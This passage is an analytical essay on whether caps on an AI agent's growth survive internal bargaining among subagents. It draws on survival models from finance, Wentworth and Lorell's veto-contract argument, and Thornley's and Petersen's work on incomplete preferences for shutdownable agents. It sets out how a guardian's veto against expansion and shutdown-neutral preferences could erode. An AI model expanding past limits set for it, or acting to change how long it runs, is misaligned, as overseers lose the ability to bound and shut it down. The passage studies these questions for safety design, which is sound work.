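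Chen and Huang, in *On the Role of Risk Preference in Survivability*, saw a similar pattern in a simulated stock market. They had 40 artificial investors, five for each of eight ways of choosing investments, learn to forecast and invest by trial and error. On average over 100 runs of up to 500 periods, the investors with logarithmic utility took over. Those with linear utility lost out, as did those with the kind of function used here as a soft cap.

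In a second experiment, 55 investors had values of γ from 0 to 1. After 100 periods, those below 0.6 had lost nearly all their wealth, while those at 0.9 did about as well as those at 1. The risk-neutral investors earned a higher average return than the logarithmic ones (2.37 against 2.04), but the variance of their returns was four times as high. Chen and Huang tried no value above 1 in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether investors can be too cautious as well as too bold. They doubt that investment performance explains the result and point instead to the logarithmic investors' unusually steady saving.

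Risk neutrality can also cause firms to fail. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly fail in finite time. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever, so after a long time practically none of the surviving firms are maximisers.

*The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) models investors who choose between cash and risky bonds, and shows that an inaccurate belief can compensate for an unsuitable appetite for risk. Risk-neutral investors put all their wealth in one or the other, so their wealth swings widely. In one numerical example, the optimists who buy bonds start with about 48% of the wealth. A single good outcome raises their share to 69%, and a single bad one lowers it to 31%. In the long run, the wealth of a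 risk-neutral population goes to people who are too pessimistic, because their pessimism keeps them from taking too much risk. When investors are more risk-averse, with γ above 1, it goes to people who are too optimistic.

### Reconciling ruin with the survival index

The two sets of results concern different choices. Datta and Sethi's investors reinvest all their wealth, so only their choice of investments matters, and a logarithmic investor with accurate beliefs chooses best. Traders in Yan's model also decide how much to consume now and how much to save. In a growing economy, a trader with a low γ is more willing to save because she doesn't mind having much less now than later.

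Chen and Huang describe a long debate over this difference. Blume and Easley (1992) argued that a market could favour a logarithmic investor with wrong beliefs over an accurate investor with another utility function. Sandroni (2000) showed that accurate traders survive whatever their appetite for risk, once traders choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006) confirmed this for complete markets, in a model where the total stays within fixed limits. Chen and Huang's simulated investors also chose their own saving rates, and the logarithmic ones still won. But these investors could only approximate the best plan, so the simulation is evidence about imperfect learners, not a counterexample to the theorem.

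The models behind the index also rule out total ruin. Under power utility with any γ above zero, marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so no trader stakes everything. Total resources are set outside the model, so a bold trader can lose resources only to another trader, whereas the gambler's losses reduce the total in her world.

If an agent's total grows for reasons that its subagents don't control, the index is the better guide, and a low γ helps. If an unbounded subagent decides how the agent gambles with its total, the betting example is the better guide. Suppose the agent stakes half of its total on the 60% bet in each round. Its expected total rises by 10% a round, but if it starts with 100 units and wins 60 of 100 rounds, it ends with only about 3.3. Under the contract in the table, the capped subagent would get about 2.9 of these.

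Both results concern typical growth. The Kelly criterion maximises it, and the index favours a low γ only when it is positive. An unbounded subagent therefore gains from its appetite unless that appetite leads the agent to take risks that make its typical growth negative.

Selection between whole agents may even favour a mixture of appetites for risk. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) studies populations whose members choose between a safe option and a risky one that turns out the same way for everyone who takes it. In one example, the safe option gives each member one offspring, and the risky one gives either 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. In the long run, the population doesn't grow if everyone makes the same choice, but it grows by an average of 25% per generation if half take the risk.

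Heller and Nehama find that an even spread of γ from 0 to 2 comes close to the best possible growth rate. At γ = 2 the function is −1/c, which has a ceiling. By analogy, an agent with some cautious, bounded subagents could outgrow one with only bold ones. But their model gives every generation the same mix of attitudes. Internal trade could erode the mix that helped an agent grow unless the agent regularly restored its subagents' shares, as in the earlier proposal for a new split each period.

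### What repeated trade selects for

These models provide stronger support for selection of patience and accuracy than for selection of unbounded goals. Patience and accuracy help whether the total grows, shrinks or stays the same, at least among traders with the same power utility function. A larger appetite helps only if typical growth is positive, the parties can trade claims on future resources, and nobody's appetite leads to ruin. When all three conditions hold, a subagent with a soft cap ends up with a negligible share, even if it is more patient or accurate.

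Appetite may matter more among subagents than among investors. Investors often disagree about the future, but the subagents of one agent may all rely on the same forecasts, so none can gain by forecasting more accurately than the others. If they also discount the future at the same rate, only differences in appetite can give one an advantage over another.

It is still uncertain how far the index applies, because power utility uses γ to measure both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2011) separates these two traits and finds that traders with different beliefs can both survive, or that either may come to dominate. A capped subagent that disliked risk but was willing to wait could therefore do better than the index implies. Nobody has worked out that case for a capped and an unbounded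 goal.

### Internal markets that people have built

Some AI systems have contained real internal markets. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum built a program named Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which small agents compete to act. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum explains that the price of using an agent comes to reflect the reward the program can expect from using it. The agent with the highest estimate of this reward acts next, and a new agent can enter only if it is worth more than its direct competitors. By accumulating useful agents and eliminating poor ones, the program learned to solve puzzles that involved copying a stack of blocks. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) continued this work with an economy of program modules that gives each module credit for its own contribution.

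*Economy of Minds* applies the idea to a population of agents that bid in auctions for the right to act, pay one another and accumulate wealth from rewards. New variants are based on wealthy agents, so success affects which kinds of agents exist as well as how much each one owns. In the market models, by contrast, traders' characteristics never change.

These systems show that an internal market can move influence towards the parts of a program that earn the most. They don't test trade between capped and unbounded goals, because their agents compete for earnings and have no separate uses for what they earn. A test would need some agents that stopped benefiting from wealth beyond a set amount. If such an agent also stopped bidding once it had enough, it would lose its turn to act, however useful it was. Control would then shift to the agents that kept bidding, even though no capped agent had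 given anything away.

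## Whether a veto survives once subagents can sign contracts

A subagent that objects to growth can enforce a limit if it can veto every step past that limit. In Wentworth's committee model, every member has such a veto, but members can only accept or refuse the trades they are offered. Nate Soares objected that members who could also make deals with each other would bargain their vetoes away. *Why Not Subagents?* sets out this argument and credits Soares with changing Wentworth's mind.

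### Gains that vetoes leave unclaimed

Soares made the point with a market of two traders, Alice and Bob. One offer would cost Alice a pepper and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and cost Bob two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so neither trade happens. If they accepted both and Alice then handed Bob a pepper, each would end up one pepper better off.

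A promise made in advance can replace a side payment. Suppose the market is about to receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Even if neither can pay the other afterwards, both gain by promising now to accept whichever offer comes. Each gives up the power to veto a $1 loss in exchange for a 50% chance of $1 million.

Soares grants that many existing systems miss gains of this kind. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, don't negotiate over energy. He expects advanced AI systems to be better at capturing these gains. One commenter doubts that intelligence solves the whole problem, because a deal between distant parts of a large mind may have to pass through many intermediaries, each of which must gain from its own step. The commenter compares this to a villager in medieval France trying to send $10 to a villager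 in China. The argument is therefore most convincing for a few subagents that can deal with each other directly.

### A guardian and an expander

Wentworth and Lorell use pizza toppings as their example, but a limit on growth can have the same structure. Let A be a modest project, B a better modest project and C an expansion past the limit. The guardian subagent ranks them B, A, C from best to worst, and the expander subagent ranks them C, B, A. Each vetoes any move to an option it ranks below the current one.

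| Move | Guardian | Expander | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | accepts | accepts | goes ahead |
| B to A | vetoes | vetoes | blocked |
| A to C | vetoes | accepts | blocked |
| B to C | vetoes | accepts | blocked |
| C to A | accepts | vetoes | blocked |
| C to B | accepts | vetoes | blocked |

The committee prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, a pattern Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, the committee lacks a preference rather than being indifferent, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

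Suppose the agent starts each of 100 runs idle, which both subagents rank last. Its first opportunity is A in 60 runs and C in 40, and it takes whichever comes. Its second opportunity is equally likely to be B or C. Of the 60 runs in which it took A first, it moves to B in 30, and the guardian blocks a move to C in the other 30. In the 40 runs in which it took C first, the expander blocks any move to B. The agent therefore ends with A in 30 runs, B in 30 and C in 40.

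Before the first opportunity arrives, the subagents could sign a contract in which the guardian agrees to stop vetoing moves from A to C and the expander agrees to stop vetoing moves from C to B. If both waivers were certain, 30 runs would move into C and only 20 would move out, so expansion would become more common. To keep C at 40 runs, the guardian's waiver should take effect with probability 2/3, decided by a single random draw when they sign.

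| Which of the two vetoes still apply | Runs ending in A | Runs ending in B | Runs ending in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (no contract) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Neither (probability 2/3) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the guardian's (probability 1/3) | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Average under the contract | 10 | 50 | 40 |

On average, the contract turns 20 runs of A into runs of B and leaves the frequency of C unchanged. Both subagents prefer B to A, so both gain, however much the guardian dislikes expansion. But the guardian's cap no longer always holds. An agent that had a modest project never expanded without the contract, but now a lottery allows it to expand two times out of three.

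If the guardian's waiver takes effect, the agent acts on a complete ranking of B, C, A. If it doesn't, the agent will move from A or C to B but won't move between A and C. A utility function that scores A and C equally also describes that behaviour, as long as the agent keeps what it has when two options tie.

### Why the bargaining ends in a utility function

The general proof assumes a finite number of options and has three steps. The first shows that strong incompleteness always makes some gain possible. Let p be the probability that the guardian's waiver takes effect and q the probability that the expander's does. C becomes more frequent as p rises and less frequent as q rises. If C is more frequent at p = q = 1 than it was without a contract, we can keep q at 1 and lower p. C would be less frequent than it originally was at p = 0, so some value of p in between restores the original frequency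 exactly. If C is less frequent at p = q = 1, we can keep p at 1 and lower q instead. Either way, some probability moves from A to B, and the overall probability of C stays the same.

The second step shows that an agent without strong incompleteness has a utility function. It starts with each option in its own group and merges two groups whenever the agent has no preference between any option in one and any option in the other. When no more groups can merge, the agent has at least one preference between any two of them.

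Suppose the agent prefers x, in one group, to y, in another, and let z be a second option in y's group, so that the agent has no preference between y and z. If it also had no preference between x and z, z would be unranked against both x and y, which is strong incompleteness. So it must prefer one of x and z to the other. If it preferred z to x, it would also have to prefer z to y, because it prefers x to y. But it has no preference between y and z, so it prefers x to z. Repeating this argument shows that it prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives the utility function.

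The third step combines these. The subagents can all gain from another contract as long as any strong incompleteness remains, and once none remains, the agent behaves as a utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a breakdown in bargaining could leave the subagents with something worse. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. One unresolved problem is that an agent that has B instead of A may later face different options, which could change the other frequencies.

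The first step also fails if the agent never reaches C without a contract. If every run in the example began with A, the guardian's veto would keep expansion at zero. The expander would have no expansion to give up, and the guardian's waiver would turn some runs of A into C without producing any more of B, so the guardian would refuse to sign. This follows from the model, though Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss it. A limit that the agent already breaks some of the time is therefore much more vulnerable to the contract than one that has held from the start.

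### How much expansion the subagents might agree to

The proof keeps C's frequency constant to guarantee that everyone gains, but real bargainers don't have to. Suppose each subagent values its favourite option at 2, the next at 1 and the last at 0. If both always waive their vetoes, the guardian's total over the 100 runs rises from 90 to 100 and the expander's from 110 to 150. The guardian accepts 10 more runs of expansion because it also gets 20 more runs of its favourite project. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the guardian waives its veto with probability 5/6, and the agent expands in 45 runs.

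A guardian that objected more strongly to expansion would concede less. If it valued B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0, the Nash solution would set its waiver at about 0.54, and the agent would expand in about 36 runs, fewer than with no contract. So contracts don't necessarily make an agent expand more. They replace a fixed rule with a frequency that depends on how strong each side's preferences are.

A guardian would trade away its veto even if its objection to expansion were infinitely strong. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot can be both useful and willing to shut down only if some of its preferences outweigh others by an infinite amount. A guardian built this way would put any reduction in the chance of expansion ahead of any improvement to the modest project. It would reject every contract that raised expansion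 above 40 runs, but it would still sign the one that keeps expansion at 40, because that contract gives it B more often without making expansion more likely.

In the third row of the second table, which is better for the guardian, only the expander waives its veto and the agent expands in 20 runs. No other choice of waivers would make one subagent better off without hurting the other, so a firm veto is compatible with efficiency. But the expander's total falls from 110 to 90, so it would want something in return, such as spare units or a concession on another decision. If the guardian could not give up its veto and no such compensation were available, the subagents would be stuck with the original 30, 30 and 40. Thorstad (2026) raises a similar worry in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, where he argues that technical methods for making AI systems accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax"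 on performance. Here the tax would be the 20 runs in which the agent misses the better project.

### What the deal requires

Wentworth and Lorell list several conditions, one of which is that the subagents agree on which offers are likely. Suppose the expander thinks B and C are equally likely as second opportunities, while the guardian thinks B has only a 10% chance. The guardian would expect the expander's waiver to prevent expansion in only four runs, and its own waiver to allow it in up to 54. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, no pair of waiver probabilities would suit both subagents. Wentworth and Lorell note that subagents who disagree can also bet with each other or sell insurance, which might make a deal possible again.

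Their subagents are also inconsistent about the future, ignoring later offers when deciding whether to accept a trade but thinking ahead when they sign contracts. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the foresight could come from a designer, from evolution or from an AI's training process. If the subagents always looked ahead, the value of each option would depend on what it could be swapped for later and how much time was left. The contract would then need to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

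Wentworth accepts that if a trade has no chance of being offered, the agent is indifferent between adding a preference about it and leaving the gap. He expects such cases to be rare in a world with many opportunities to trade.

Enforcement is a bigger problem for the guardian. Suppose an agent has A and can reach B only by going through C. Both subagents would be glad to end up with B, but the guardian must first allow the move to C, which is the expander's favourite outcome and the guardian's least favourite. Once the agent is at C, the expander has to give up its favourite outcome to keep its promise to move on to B. If nothing enforces that promise, the agent stays at C. A guardian that foresaw this would keep its veto.

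Financial markets offer a rough test. Wentworth and Lorell observe that most economists don't think a real market behaves like a single utility maximiser. If they are right, traders are missing out on gains, and a third party could earn a share by arranging the contracts. Wentworth and Lorell see this as a business opportunity, but the missed gains could equally mean that beliefs, foresight and enforcement are seldom good enough for such deals, even among people strongly motivated to make money.

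### Looking past the next offer

Elliott Thornley, whose work on AI shutdown relies on incomplete preferences, replied that the argument depends on a short-sighted veto rule. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which the agent considers whole sequences of trades and rules out any that leads to a worse result than another available sequence. A result is worse if some subagent ranks it lower and none ranks it higher. The agent can then pick at random from the remaining sequences.

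When B is reachable only through C, the short-sighted committee stays at A. An agent following the Caprice Rule moves to C because it sees that it can then reach B, which both subagents prefer to A. It needs no contract to do this, and it still has no preference between B and C.

Thornley thinks advanced agents have no reason to complete their preferences. An agent that looks ahead can already avoid inferior results, and one that doesn't look ahead never finds out what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and compare lotteries in the same way.

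In the remaining case, where a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, Thornley argues that completing the preferences helps only if some kinds of opportunity are more common than others. Suppose the agent must choose between a modest project and an expansion. Half the time, choosing the expansion would later lead to a better modest project, and the other half, choosing the modest project would later lead to a better expansion. The agent misses an improvement in half of all cases whichever it chooses, so committing to one option gains nothing. If choosing the expansion led to the improvement 60% of the time, committing to expand would reduce the missed improvements to 40% of cases.

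Petersen formalizes this reply with a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent picks any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan previously beat. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its own preferences. According to Petersen, the contract argument wrongly assumes that the agent looks only one step ahead and gives up its current option only for something it prefers.

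But those two assumptions gave the guardian its veto. Both Thornley's rule and Petersen's allow an agent that passes through C to stay there, since neither ranks B above C. The short-sighted committee would have stayed at A, which the guardian prefers to C. These replies therefore defend incomplete preferences but don't protect the cap. Thornley adds that the Caprice Rule already produces the shift from A to B that the contract was meant to bring about, so an agent that follows the rule makes the guardian's concession without its consent.

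A veto over whole plans might do better. The agent could discard inferior plans, as Thornley and Petersen recommend, and then discard any plan whose result some subagent ranks below the agent's starting point. If the agent starts at A, only the plan that ends in B would remain. The agent would have to keep comparing results with A after it reached C; otherwise the expander could veto the last step. This rule extends their proposals. When the offers are uncertain, however, a guardian that judges plans by their average result will approve the plan in the contract, including the lottery.

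### Sticking to a plan

An agent that keeps comparing its options with its starting point is doing what philosophers call resolute choice: it forms a plan and carries it out even if the plan looks less attractive later. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) relies on resolute choice to explain why an agent could keep its incomplete preferences without anyone exploiting them.

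Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by contrast, argues that rationality requires complete preferences because an agent without them may end up paying for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson also argues that resolute choice, or sticking to a plan, is irrational, since what an agent prefers now shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Thornley replies that someone building an agent doesn't need to settle this. Sticking to a plan is clearly possible, and if training can produce agents that do it, such exploitation gives those agents no reason to complete their preferences.

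The reply works for a guardian and an expander only if the plan binds both of them. A designer may be able to arrange that by training a single agent to follow its plans. But if two subagents can each reconsider, the enforcement problem returns, because the expander would do better by dropping the plan at C.

### Do later choices close the gaps anyway?

Even without contracts, an agent might gradually commit itself through its choices. If it has turned down B and must not accept anything worse than B, it can no longer take some options it otherwise could. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. After enough choices, the agent might act as if its preferences were complete.

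He responds, for an agent that can foresee its possible choices, by separating what the agent may choose from what it does choose. For example, a mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that is equally far away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. That doesn't mean it prefers hay, since it could just as well have gone for the water.

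Surprises are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent chooses C over B, believing the choice is final, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to switch to A. It has no preference between A and C, but A is worse than B, which it gave up. Petersen's rule for such cases makes it stay with C, so the earlier choice has locked the expansion in.

Petersen proves that this effect has a limit. The proof applies when the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. If no new options appear, later choices never force the agent to pick a particular one of the options it can't compare. If new ones do appear, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. The proof covers surprises about which options are available, but not chance events within the choices themselves. In the guardian's case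 there are two classes, modest projects and expansions, so the best of each always remains open.

Wentworth objects, in the comments on Petersen's post, that this measures the wrong thing. He argues that the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at the start. Petersen answers that the agent could pick differently if it faced the same options again, so no single ranking describes it. That is a fair defence of the claim that its preferences stay incomplete. But a guardian cares whether the agent expands, so a proof that expansion always remains permissible does not reassure it.

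### Agents with gaps but no committee

The contract argument may not apply, because the committee model only describes behaviour. Petersen points out that an agent can have incomplete preferences without containing any subagents that could sign a contract. Other commenters accept that a committee can represent any such agent, but deny that this means the agent would respond to a contract as a committee would.

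More than one set of subagents can represent the same preferences. Petersen's preferred representation includes every ranking consistent with the agent's incomplete preferences, with ties allowed. For an agent that prefers B to A and can't place C, there are five such rankings. They include the guardian's, the expander's, and B, C, A, which the agent adopts when both vetoes lapse. Wentworth replies that two subagents are enough to reproduce the preferences, and that he uses them mainly because they make the problem easier to think about. Another commenter argues that a single agent could notice the same opportunity and make the trade between its own possible rankings. That seems possible, but the agent would need a reason to treat those rankings as parties whose gains count separately, whereas a guardian that really holds a veto already has one.

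Thornley's proposal for AI shutdown uses gaps in an agent's preferences without a guardian. He wants to train agents to have preferences between futures in which they run for the same length of time, but not between futures of different lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run. He compares it to a customer who has no favourite ice cream flavour, gets a free one by spinning a wheel, and wouldn't bribe the shop to make mint more likely. Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents this way by reducing their reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and the method worked well in that setting.

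He also cites a suggestion that the same idea could apply wherever designers want preferences within categories but not between them. Modest projects and expansions could be two such categories. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of expanding and could raise it to 90% by spending one unit. By Thornley's reasoning it would refuse, because it would end up a unit poorer whether or not it expanded. It would refuse to spend a unit on lowering the chance for the same reason. If it could expand without spending anything, it might do so by chance, because Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random, whereas Wentworth defines it as keeping what one has.

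Such an agent has no guardian whose veto an expander could buy, but it may not protect the gaps in its preferences either. In his exchange with Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley conceded that an agent has no obvious reason to stop someone from turning a gap into a preference. If it came to prefer expansion to modest projects, its choices would still be ones its current preferences allow. He called this a serious limitation and suggested training agents to value keeping their current preferences.
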